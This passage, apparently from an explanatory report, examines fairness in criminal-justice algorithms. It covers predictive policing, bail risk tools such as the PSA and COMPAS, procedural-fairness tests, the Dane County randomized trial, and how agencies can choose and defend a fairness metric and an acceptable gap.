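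Residents have complained of both too much policing and too little. Semsar and colleagues recount that the 2015 protests in Baltimore, after Freddie Gray died from injuries he suffered in police custody, were about wrongful arrests and heavy surveillance but also slow responses to calls for help. Police then pulled back for about a month, and arrests fell while shootings rose. Defenders can cite this as a warning against reducing policing, although looters had also taken large amounts of narcotics from pharmacies, which may have contributed to the violence.

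The argument is strong for crimes like shootings and burglary, where victims want help, but much weaker for drug possession. It also justifies patrols only to the extent that they work. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview by Jillian Snider, says that hot spots policing has one of the strongest bodies of evidence in criminology, but that the results of place-based prediction have been mixed. A city could therefore accept the defenders' argument about protection and still decide that an ordinary crime map is good enough.

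People who have a claim to police protection still have a claim not to be stopped needlessly. An officer parked in a marked car outside a shop may deter robbers without searching anyone. If a department can protect East with 400 stops a year but makes 800, East's crime rate doesn't justify the other 400.

### What police use in 2026

Most of the systems in the famous studies are no longer in use. The company behind PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, more than three years after Los Angeles dropped its software. Other place-based programmes have continued. R Street Institute still sees promise in forecasting if police use safeguards and check that the tools work.

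Some newer systems draw on much more than crime records. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page described an investigation by the news site 404 Media in September 2026. It found that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers who aren't suspected of a specific crime. British police forces plan to share far more intelligence with one another, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). They are developing tools with the software company Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone data.

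The British tools are used more for investigations than for forecasts. The Border Patrol's units do make predictions, but they single out drivers rather than neighbourhoods. Residents of a patrolled street may be safer from burglars, but a driver stopped because of their bank records bears the burden without any obvious protection in return.

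## What does a fair procedure require when a score is part of it?

If police pull over a driver because of his bank records, he may never learn why, so he can't tell them that the records are wrong. This is a problem with the procedure, and most fairness metrics don't cover it because they compare results. Some computer scientists have tried to measure the fairness of the process itself.

### Asking people which inputs are fair

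One approach is to ask the public what information a tool should be allowed to use. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans whether it would be fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in deciding on bail. The table gives the answers of the 196 recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online work.

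| Information about the defendant | Share who called it fair |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

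The other 380 people, whom a survey firm chose to resemble the US population, put the inputs in a similar order but agreed with one another less. None of the ten inputs is race or sex, so people were objecting to more than discrimination. In a pilot survey, the reason people gave most often was the relevance of the information. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, reports the same preference for relevant inputs in other studies.

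In a related paper, Grgić-Hlača and other colleagues turned such answers into a metric called process fairness, the share of people who consider every one of a model's inputs fair. A tool that used current charges and friends' criminal records could therefore score no higher than 26 percent, however little weight it gave the friends' records. Adding an input can never raise this share, so a developer can always score well by using almost no information, though the tool will be less accurate.

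The survey also found that people disagreed more about facts than about morals. Participants rated each input on eight properties, such as whether it is relevant, whether a person can change it and whether it makes someone more likely to break the terms of bail. A single statistical model using only these ratings predicted 88 percent of their judgments about fairness. Participants agreed least about cause and effect. For example, people may disagree about whether having friends with criminal records leads someone into crime, and a survey of their opinions can't show who is right.

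### Comparing the reasons behind two scores

In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Wang, Huang and colleagues object that a list of inputs doesn't show how a model uses them. They ask whether the model weighs the same facts the same way for similar people from different groups. If it doesn't, the differences can cancel out in the final rates, as Ferrara pointed out.

To test for this, Wang and colleagues measure how much each input contributed to a score, mainly with a method called SHAP. It divides the difference between a person's score and the average score among the inputs. The 22-year-old shoplifter's 7 points came from his age (2), a pending charge (3), a misdemeanour (1) and a missed court date (1). Suppose the average defendant has 3 points, made up of 1 for age, 1 for pending charges, and half a point each for misdemeanours and missed court dates. The SHAP explanation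 of the shoplifter's score is then +1 for age, +2 for the pending charge, and +0.5 each for the misdemeanour and the missed court date. These add up to the 4 points between his score and the average.

The test compares many such explanations:

1. The researcher picks 50 people at random from one group and finds the most similar person in the other group for each. She then does the same in reverse, which gives her 100 pairs.
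2. She calculates an explanation for everyone in the pairs.
3. She measures how far the explanations for one group, taken together, differ from those for the other.
4. She shuffles people between the groups at random, many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If this happens more than 5 percent of the time, the model passes.

Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs, and compared Black defendants with everyone else. On average, the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones 62 percent of the time, so the model passed easily. But it failed all three outcome metrics they tried. For example, the share of people it predicted would reoffend differed between the groups by 24 percentage points, above their limit of 10. They concluded that the model's process was relatively unbiased although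 its results were not, and that a model can use race as an input without having an unfair process.

Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness, though, because it means only that the test found no clear difference. Wang and colleagues report that with too few pairs, the test could miss bias they had deliberately built into a model. In a small dataset, the people in each pair may not be very alike, which can make a fair model look unfair. The researchers therefore recommend choosing pairs from at least 1,000 people.

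Even with perfect pairs, a simple checklist like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would pass the test automatically, so the test would reveal little about it. If a man has a longer record only because police patrol his street more heavily, the researcher will pair him with someone who has the same record but committed more crime. The test measures formal justice in both the steps of a calculation and its result.

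Popoola and Sheppard (2026) warn in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that nobody can certify a process as fair from explanations calculated afterwards. Other researchers have deliberately built discriminatory models for which these methods produce innocent-looking explanations.

### Removing the unjust steps

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, begin with how the data came about. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark some arrows as objectionable. In a diagram for a bail tool, an arrow from a man's conduct to his arrest record might be acceptable, but one from police patrols to the same record might be objectionable.

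Developers often deal with an objectionable arrow by training the model under a rule that limits the effect of group membership on the score. Tang and colleagues show that this can also change the influence of the acceptable arrows, which they call "disguised procedural unfairness". The model might give less weight to convictions, for example, just because that was a convenient way to satisfy the rule. They propose training the model without the rule and then, when scoring people, putting a fixed reference value in place of whatever came through the objectionable arrow. The county would score every defendant as if he lived in a lightly patrolled district, and his conduct would count as much as before. They choose the reference value that most benefits the worst-off, a criterion they take from Rawls.

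Somebody still has to draw the diagram and decide which arrows are objectionable. These tasks mostly involve questions about causes, and the people in the 2018 survey agreed least on those questions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warned that it would be hard to get the public to accept any single diagram.

### What lawyers mean by procedure

A county could adopt a tool that passes all these tests and still never tell defendants that they have a score. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, call it "narrow and misguided" to treat a model's inputs as its procedure. They argue that procedural justice in law concerns the rules and institutions that guide officials' decisions. They would examine the system around the algorithm, including whether people can contest a result and whether the agency did its due diligence.

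Lawyers usually divide a fair procedure into notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal. Courts often use the *Mathews* balancing test to decide how much of each the US Constitution requires, but a county can plan for all four whatever the legal minimum is. Suppose again that the missed court date on the shoplifter's record belongs to another man with the same name, and that without it the shoplifter's score would be 4 instead of 5.

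*Notice* means he learns about the score, and the facts behind it, early enough to check them. This can be simple. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which court staff printed a sheet with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history. But if his lawyer gets such a sheet only as the clerk calls the case, they have no time to find out whose missed date it was.

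*Reasons* have to cover both the points and the matrix that turns PSA scores into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local officials design this matrix around their policies, their state's law and the services they can afford. The shoplifter might accept his score and still object that the county recommends cash bail for everyone with that score. He needs to see the matrix to make that argument.

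A defendant also needs to know how the judge weighed the recommendation. PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the public defender wanted him released without paying. The official in charge said it was "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", so the man went home. If the recommendation had been for cash, the same explanation would have given him nothing specific to challenge.

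Explanations that help a defendant may not interest a judge. In the 2022 study, researchers showed eight judges how a PSA recommendation would change if a fact about the defendant were different. The judges first mistook these hypothetical facts for real ones, then ignored them because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Ignoring them is reasonable if the record is right, but the shoplifter's record is wrong, so "without the missed date, the score would be 4" describes his actual case.

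A *hearing* gives him the chance to say so before the decision, to someone who can act on it. In four Utah counties, judges made the first decision about release by reading paper files, without a live hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) lists the information they had: the charges, a police affidavit, whatever they found in an online search for the defendant's criminal history and, in some cases, the PSA. None of it came from the defendant. A court that decides this way could let a lawyer send in corrections, or bring the defendant before a judge soon afterwards.

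On *appeal*, a second official has to look at the court records behind the score, because running the tool again on the same answers will produce another 5. The court must therefore have kept the answers used to produce the original score. It should also correct the database, or the other man's missed date will reappear the next time police arrest the shoplifter.

All this has to happen quickly. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after facial recognition software linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She had proof that she had been in Tennessee at the time, but a judge did not dismiss the charges until 24 December, more than five months after her arrest. The software produced a match rather than a risk score, but the delay would have been the same problem with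 a score.

Agencies tend to resist these protections, according to Narayanan, because the protections require staff and agencies often bought the software to save on staff. He thinks it has been much easier to get agencies to fix statistical disparities. One of his examples is the Netherlands, where officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and without a chance to appeal. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

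### An even-handed score in uneven hands

A county can do all of this, use a tool that passes the usual metrics, and still make uneven decisions, because officials choose how to use the score.

The sociologist Angèle Christin observed American criminal courts for *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) and found a wide gap between how scoring tools were supposed to work and what people did with them. Judges and prosecutors often paid little attention to the scores. Some probation officers adjusted the information they entered until the tool gave the score they thought a defendant should have. Fieldwork like this can't show how common the practice is, but where it happens, the tool's error rates partly reflect the probation officers' judgment.

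Judges can be right to override a score. Narayanan cites two studies of judges who did so. In one, judges departed from risk scores to be lenient with young defendants, whom they considered less to blame. In the other, about 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they knew things about the defendant that the tool did not use.

Departures from the score become a problem when they depend on who the defendant is. A 2011 law in Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override that default. The economist Alex Albright reported in 2019 that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A defendant's wealth may also affect how judges respond to a score. In a 2020 experiment, Jennifer Skeem and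 colleagues gave judges invented cases to sentence. Adding a risk assessment made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a richer one.

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which Narayanan quotes, found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after the state introduced risk assessment. The main reason was that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within a county, release rates rose about equally for both groups.

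In an invented example, a rural county has 800 white and 200 Black defendants, and a city has 200 white and 800 Black defendants. Judges in both places release 40 percent of each group. After the state introduces a tool, the rural judges release 70 percent of each group and the city judges release 50 percent. Across the state, the release rate is now 66 percent for white defendants and 54 percent for Black defendants, although no judge treats the two groups differently. The state would have to find out why the city's judges changed so little, because changing the tool's error rates would not narrow the gap.

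Stevenson and Albright differ on how much of the problem arose in individual courtrooms, which affects the remedy. Training judges might help with uneven overrides, but it would not help with a gap between counties.

### The trial in Dane County

The Kentucky studies had to separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed in the state. In Dane County, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A commissioner decides there on release at a defendant's first appearance, and court staff printed the PSA sheet for the commissioner only if the case number ended in an even digit. The commissioner mainly chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets defendants go home without paying.

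In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the interim data. Decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30 percent of cases without the sheet and 24 percent with it, so seeing the recommendation seems to have changed roughly one decision in 18. When decisions still differed with the sheet, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. Seeing the recommendation did not make decisions more accurate. Following it every time would have made them worse, largely because it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

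According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the interim data also suggest that the sheet led to more lenient decisions for women and made little difference for men, although the PSA does not use the defendant's sex.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues summarised the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. This was clearest for people who, like the shoplifter, scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest.

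| Decision for people with a score of 5 | With the PSA | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Yet the tool made no significant difference to new crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. With the tool, 28 percent of people had new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent without it. The trial found none of the improvements the county had hoped for, though it could have missed a small effect.

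Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have predicted badly in this county, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail may also do less than officials think. They estimate that only about 5 percent of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The rest would do the same either way, so even a perfect forecast could improve little.

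The county didn't wait for these results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December, announced that staff would print the sheet for all eligible defendants from January 2020. By the standard of due diligence that Xiang and Raji have in mind, the county deserves credit for running a trial that few others have attempted, and some criticism for extending the tool four years before it knew the outcome.

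Results were better in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. After adopting the PSA in 2014, the county released more defendants without an increase in missed hearings or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county changed other bail policies at the same time, and these may have mattered more than the score.

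### Is the score the right thing to call fair?

Results like these support Narayanan's argument that it is a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because fairness belongs to the whole system that makes the decision, including its officials, its rules and the people it decides about. He calls fairness metrics "at best diagnostics". Unequal error rates may alert a county to discrimination somewhere in the system, but making the rates equal doesn't remove that discrimination.

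His complaint is partly about which questions researchers choose. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the Dane County data to design better recommendations about bail. It mentions that a defendant's means affect whether he can pay, but it changes only the algorithm. That limit is sensible for one statistics paper, but if every researcher adopts it, the county will get better advice on which defendants to ask for money without any advice on whether it should require money at all.

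The same is true of what happens before court. The Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice* reports that Black residents made up 5 percent of Dane County's population but 44 percent of the people referred to its pretrial services between 2018 and 2020. Equal error rates among the people referred would not explain why so many of them were Black.

Narayanan would rather researchers studied these "algorithmic bureaucracies" as a whole, including what human review costs and how much risk justifies jail. On the question of risk, he cites Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents were so averse to even short stays that, by Stevenson and Mayson's estimate, no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain. Hypothetical choices are a shaky basis for policy, but a county still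 has to set a threshold, and it can't derive one from a metric that compares groups.

Defenders of metrics reply that a score is the part of the system that outsiders can check. Xiang and Raji, who are also critics, say that discrimination should in theory be easier to measure in an algorithm than in people. A researcher can run a tool on thousands of old cases and repeat the test after every change, which she can't do with a judge. Such scrutiny has also led to changes. Narayanan himself mentions that British police changed their Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects by risk, after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. Amazon scrapped its CV-screening software after finding that it was biased against women.

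He answers that such cases are rare and took public pressure and sometimes the threat of legal action. They were also the easy cases, where the algorithm itself was the problem and could be fixed without settling a political argument.

The two sides disagree less than the phrase "category error" suggests. Albright and Stevenson found the problems in Kentucky by comparing numbers for Black and white defendants, as a fairness metric does, and they compared judges' decisions as well as scores. A county could do the same if it recorded each recommendation, the decision that followed and the judge's reason for any departure. It would then know whether its judges overrode the tool more often for one group, although it would still have to look at individual files to learn why.

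In 2026, Dane County began a review of its pretrial system that goes beyond its scores, covering the process from a person's first contact with police to the end of the case, according to WisPolitics' *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project*.

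## How can an agency choose a metric and defend the choice?

A county reviewing its bail system can quickly calculate a dozen fairness metrics. Some will look good and others bad, because an imperfect tool can't satisfy them all when base rates differ between groups. The county needs a non-statistical reason for giving one metric priority.

### From an idea of justice to a number

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, describe two steps for finding that reason. They distinguish a *concept*, such as fairness, from a *conception*, a worked-out account of it such as Rawls's. An agency first asks what purpose the concept should serve in its own setting and picks the conception that serves it best. It then asks what matters under that conception and looks for something measurable that matches.

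One of their examples, insurance, comes from a 2023 paper by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi. Insurance spreads costs, but people can share either the risk itself or only bad luck. In many health schemes they share the risk, so sick and healthy people pay the same, and the test of fairness is how little premiums differ. Car owners usually share only bad luck, so drivers with the same risk pay the same premium, whether or not they later crash. In that case, groups that pay the same premium should have the same expected damage, which is the insurer's version of equal predictive value. Equal average premiums for men and women would be the wrong test if one sex had fewer accidents, because its members would be paying for the other's risk.

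Rawls's difference principle can also guide bank lending. In 2018, simulations by Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that lending to the same share of each group could harm the poorer group, because more of its members got loans they couldn't repay. The principle favours the worst-off, so the bank should track the mistake that harms them most, which here is a loan that ends in default.

A county can't simply apply this argument to bail. The argument leaves out Rawls's principle of equal liberty because loans seldom affect basic liberties, but jail does affect them, and Rawls gives liberty priority over his other principles. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also admit that the loan argument relies on the influence of Rawls's theory and doesn't defend it. They expect the choice between conceptions to remain difficult, and advise agencies to state which one they adopted and why.

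### The Fairness Analytic

Mulligan and colleagues offer a checklist, the *Fairness Analytic*, to help people find out where they disagree. The table illustrates its six dimensions with questions from the dispute over COMPAS.

| Dimension | What people need to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What fairness is for and what justifies it | Is the aim to apply one rule to everybody, or to avoid unequal harm? |
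| Relationship to society | How fairness relates to justice, and how much of the system is under review | Should we judge the scores, the judges' use of them, or who ends up in jail? |
| Unfairness | Who or what can be unfair | Is it wrong in itself to rate a person by a fixed list of statistics? |
| Protection | Whom fairness protects | Does it protect only the accused, or victims too? |
| Provision | What fairness has to deliver | Does it require equal error rates, or a right to see and correct the data? |
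| Context | The setting, the period and the way of measuring | Does a tool built on data about prisoners suit people awaiting trial? |

Mulligan and colleagues suggest the two sides might well have agreed that the purpose of fairness is to treat each person with dignity and respect. They disagreed about what fairness had to provide. The checklist can't resolve that disagreement, but it can stop people from arguing about a formula when they really disagree about whom it should protect.

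The checklist is most useful before a project starts. In 2019, 16 California counties were preparing to pilot bail tools ahead of a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. The checklist could have brought out two questions about the law. The first was whether to set one cut-off for the whole state, which would have different effects in counties with different base rates. The second was whether leaving the final decision to judges was enough, or whether the state should measure how independent judges remained once they saw the scores. California's voters rejected the law in November 2020, but any state with a shared tool faces the same questions.

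### A county chooses a bail tool

Suppose a county wants a tool that flags some of the people police have just arrested. The county first decides that anyone flagged will wait in jail for up to two days for a hearing with a lawyer, and that everyone else will go home the same day.

Next, the county works out who is harmed by each kind of mistake. A person wrongly flagged loses two days and perhaps his job. If the tool misses someone dangerous, the harm falls on the person he robs or assaults. Drug arrests depend heavily on where police patrol, so the county asks for a tool that predicts only arrests for offences with a victim.

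Then the county chooses a conception. American law presumes that these people are innocent, and it would very probably forbid separate cut-offs by race. In the 2020 experiment by Galen Harrison and colleagues, more participants wanted equal false positive rates than equal accuracy. Most speakers at the county's meetings accept that some people must wait for a hearing, but they insist that people who pose no danger should face the same risk of jail whatever group they belong to. The county adopts this view, knowing that a utilitarian would care only about the total harm and that some residents object to holding anyone because of a forecast.

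This conception supports using the false positive rate. The county limits both the rate and the gap between groups, because it could otherwise close the gap by wrongly jailing more people from the group with the lower rate. No group's false positive rate may exceed 10 percent, and the gap may not exceed 5 percentage points. The county publishes these limits before it tests any tool, so that nobody can accuse it of picking a flattering number afterwards. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a similar problem in greenwashing, where companies disclose the environmental figures that make them look good.

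The county tests three options on the records of 2,000 people whom a court had released, 1,000 from each of two groups. Police later arrested 300 people from group A and 200 from group B for an offence with a victim.

| Option | Wrongly flagged (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Missed (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1, low cut-off | 140, 80 | 20%, 10% | 120, 80 |
| Tool 1, high cut-off | 70, 40 | 10%, 5% | 180, 120 |
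| Tool 2 | 70, 64 | 10%, 8% | 165, 130 |

Tool 1 with the low cut-off fails both limits. Tool 1 with the high cut-off and Tool 2 both pass, and Tool 2 has the smaller gap. But these two options wrongly flag the same number of people in group A, and Tool 2's gap is smaller only because it wrongly flags 24 more people in group B. Tool 2 also misses five fewer people overall. The county wants to protect people from being wrongly jailed, so it chooses Tool 1 with the high cut-off.

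Compared with the low cut-off, this choice halves the number of wrongful flags from 220 to 110, but it misses 300 people instead of 200. If most of the extra 100 commit assaults, many residents will think the county chose badly. Sixty of those 100 people come from group A, so if people mostly harm their neighbours, group A will also suffer most of the extra crime. The county also gives up equal predictive value, since 63 percent of flags are right in group A and 67 percent in group B.

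The limits also don't cover whether people see their scores in time to correct them, whether two days is too long to wait for a hearing, or what the county owes the people it still flags wrongly. Mulligan and colleagues recommend treating metrics as standards that may be unreasonable to violate, not as a definition of fairness. Meeting both limits answers one objection to a tool, but people can still raise the others.

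### A contest with a loophole

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held a contest to forecast which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again. It scored entries for fairness and accuracy together:

**score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap in false positive rates)**

The *Brier score* measures how far forecasts are from what happened. If a model gives someone a 70 percent chance of rearrest and police do arrest him, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is 0.09 when squared. If they don't, the error is 0.7, or 0.49 when squared. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The gap is the difference between the false positive rates for Black and white people, where any forecast of 0.5 or more counts as a flag.

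An entrant could get full marks for fairness by keeping every forecast below 0.5. The model would flag nobody, so both false positive rates would be zero and the second term would be 1. George Mohler and Michael Porter reported in 2021 that lowering all the high forecasts to the cut-off scored at least as well as more sophisticated methods.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a well-calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.190 and a gap of 3 percentage points. Its final score is 0.810 × 0.97, or about 0.786. Suppose a tenth of its forecasts are 0.6, the rest are below 0.5, and the entrant lowers the 0.6 forecasts to just under 0.5. Lowering a calibrated forecast p to 0.5 adds (p − 0.5)² to its expected squared error. That adds 0.01 for each lowered forecast, or 0.001 averaged over all forecasts, so the Brier score rises to 0.191. The gap disappears, and the final score rises to 0.809.

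An entrant could even have beaten the honest model's score of 0.786 without using a model. About 29 percent of people were rearrested in the first year, so forecasting 0.29 for everybody gives a Brier score of about 0.206 and a final score of 0.794.

A tool that flags nobody can't help a parole office decide whom to supervise more closely. The institute could have closed the loophole by requiring every entrant to flag the same number of people, much as an office with a fixed number of programme places would have to flag a set number.

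### PATTERN: a comparison written into law

Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend after release. Prisoners in the lower risk categories can generally use credits they earn on programmes to leave prison earlier. Congress largely chose the fairness metric in the First Step Act of 2018, which requires the attorney general to check each year whether similarly classified prisoners from different demographic groups reoffend at different rates. This is close to a test of equal predictive value.

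In a review published in December 2021, the National Institute of Justice found that PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners, and underpredicted violent reoffending for some prisoners of colour. Overprediction can keep someone in prison while a white prisoner who poses the same risk goes home. Underprediction has the opposite effect, so the Justice Department could not fix both problems by raising or lowering everyone's score. It has since revised the tool, so the 2021 results may not describe the current version.

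Although the tool did badly, the law was useful because it required officials to publish this particular comparison, whether or not another metric would have made the tool look better. But Congress did not say how large a difference would be acceptable.

### How large a gap is acceptable?

A county that insists on exactly equal rates will seldom find a tool that qualifies. A scale from 1 to 6 has only five places for a cut-off between flagged and unflagged people, and two groups' rates would match at one of them only by coincidence. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, therefore allow a small gap, which they call τ. The agency keeps its errors as low as it can, on the condition that false negative rates differ by no more than τ between any two groups:

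**|FNR(A) − FNR(B)| ≤ τ**

They say the agency can set τ so that at least one solution exists, and that it loses less accuracy than it would under exact parity.

The proposal needs some repairs before a bail court could use it. As printed, the total to be minimised counts only false negatives, and a tool can reduce these to zero in every group by flagging everybody, which is the reverse of the contest's loophole. The agency should instead minimise α × FNR + β × FPR, as an earlier formula in the paper does, where α and β are weights for how bad each error is.

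The condition also does little to protect people from being wrongly jailed. In the county's table, Tool 1 misses the same share of people in both groups at either cut-off, so it meets the condition. Yet with the low cut-off, it wrongly flags people in group A at twice the rate of people in group B. A county that worries about jailing people wrongly should apply the tolerance to false positives.

Someone who thinks a wrongful flag is as bad as a missed offender might set α and β equal. The formula would then favour the low cut-off, even though Tool 1 makes more mistakes with it (420) than with the high one (410), because the formula adds up rates rather than numbers of people. In this county, one percentage point of false positives is 15 people, while one point of false negatives is only 5.

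The fundamental objection, according to Wu and colleagues themselves, is that whoever sets τ may know in advance which group will lose by it. With a 5-point allowance, a bank could keep wrongly refusing Black applicants more often than white ones. If it reversed the gap to favour Black applicants, it would be practising affirmative action by race and would face a legal fight. Wu and colleagues want agencies to explain such compromises in language the public can follow, and to justify each adjustment by the history of the particular problem. These explanations would expose a self-serving choice of τ, but they wouldn't show which value is right.

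### Could the gap be luck?

The county measured a gap of 5 points between its two groups, exactly at its limit. But it had only 700 people in group A and 800 in group B who weren't arrested again, and with groups that small, chance could easily move the measured gap by almost 3 points either way. The true gap is probably between 2 and 8 points, so the county can't be confident that its tool meets the limit. With a tenth of the records, it couldn't be sure which group the tool treated worse.

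In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) used the contest's data to test whether racial gaps were *statistically significant*, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce. Joshi divided the records into 250 parts and trained four kinds of model 250 times each, leaving out a different part each time. Joshi then used a standard test to compare the average results for Black and white people.

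Joshi counts staying out of prison as the "positive" result, so the error rates here are converted to the usual convention, in which a flag means high risk. All four models wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Three of the four also missed a larger share of the white people who returned to prison than of the Black people who did, by 2 or 3 points. But unflagged white people were 1 to 5 points more likely to stay out of prison than unflagged Black people, which Joshi counts as unfairness to white people. The most accurate model, which was right 73.7 percent of the time, showed no significant calibration failure.

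An agency could therefore use the same results to defend a model or condemn it. Joshi concludes that researchers need stricter definitions of bias. A significance test can't provide a definition, because it shows only that a gap probably exists, not whether it is unfair.

The test also seems too sensitive, probably partly because it counts 250 runs on largely the same data as independent evidence. Joshi treats a gap of 0.1 points as significant, but the tables cover only about 25,750 people (the text says 250,000), and chance could easily produce a gap of half a point in a dataset that size. But the gaps of 4 to 9 points in wrongful flags are much too large to be due to chance.

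Chance is more likely to mislead an agency that checks many small groups. Wu and colleagues note that combining traits such as religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation can produce over a thousand groups. If an agency tested 1,000 groups at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 would seem to show bias even if the tool treated them all alike. The agency would do better to decide in advance which groups it is most worried about and what size of gap would matter, then collect enough records to measure a gap of that size.

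### Who should choose?

If nobody in the county sets a limit, the vendor's default settings will apply. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) gives American agencies a procedure to prevent this. Under this procedure, a tool that influences pretrial release counts as "substantial risk", so the head of the agency should approve a written assessment before the tool is bought. Experts with no ties to the vendor or the agency should test the tool, and the agency should reassess it every year. A committee from the affected communities should have real authority to raise concerns and recommend changes.

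The framework's glossary warns that fairness metrics may conflict, but the main text doesn't recommend one. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix D* (2026) lists a reduction in "unwarranted disparities" among the possible benefits of a tool, which leaves the agency to decide which disparities are unwarranted. An agency head could sign the assessment without noticing that it depends on a particular idea of justice. The agency could prevent this by adding a few lines that name the idea of justice, the metric and the acceptable gap.

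In September, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applied the framework to three uses: drafting police reports, helping public defenders and classifying state prisoners. The cases are hypothetical, though the one on prisoners resembles a real project in Michigan. None is about bail, and the paper doesn't endorse or reject any product.

Michigan planned to begin testing a new classification system in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026 (Cartwright, 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*). A prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move and which classes he can take. Officials expect predictions of violence to be about 30 percent more accurate, but their announcement doesn't explain how they calculated the figure. It could mean that the new system identifies 65 of every 100 violent prisoners where the old one identified 50, or that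 it makes 30 percent fewer mistakes of all kinds. In either case, predictions could still get worse for one racial group.

Recidiviz, the nonprofit that built the system, says the system uses fixed rules and doesn't classify prisoners with AI, according to *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026). The distinction matters little for fairness, because a prisoner whom fixed rules wrongly place in a higher security level loses the same classes as one misplaced by AI. The Council on Criminal Justice applies its framework to automated systems whose predictions or classifications affect decisions, which seems to include this one. It advises agencies to define success before a pilot begins and to compare the results with existing practice.

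Officials also have to decide whether to use a tool at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many state leaders start planning how to use AI before asking whether a system is appropriate. In 2019, the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* listed ten requirements that jurisdictions should address before any further use of risk tools, and judged them largely unfulfilled. If a county asks residents only which metric they prefer, it has already decided for them that a tool will be used.

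Public participation can improve the choice of metric by giving officials facts they lack. A man who lost his job after two nights in jail can describe harm from a wrongful flag that the county's records don't show, and a woman attacked by someone who had just been released can describe the harm from a miss. The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to hear from both kinds of people. Their evidence could lead the county to shorten the wait for a hearing or change its 10 percent ceiling.

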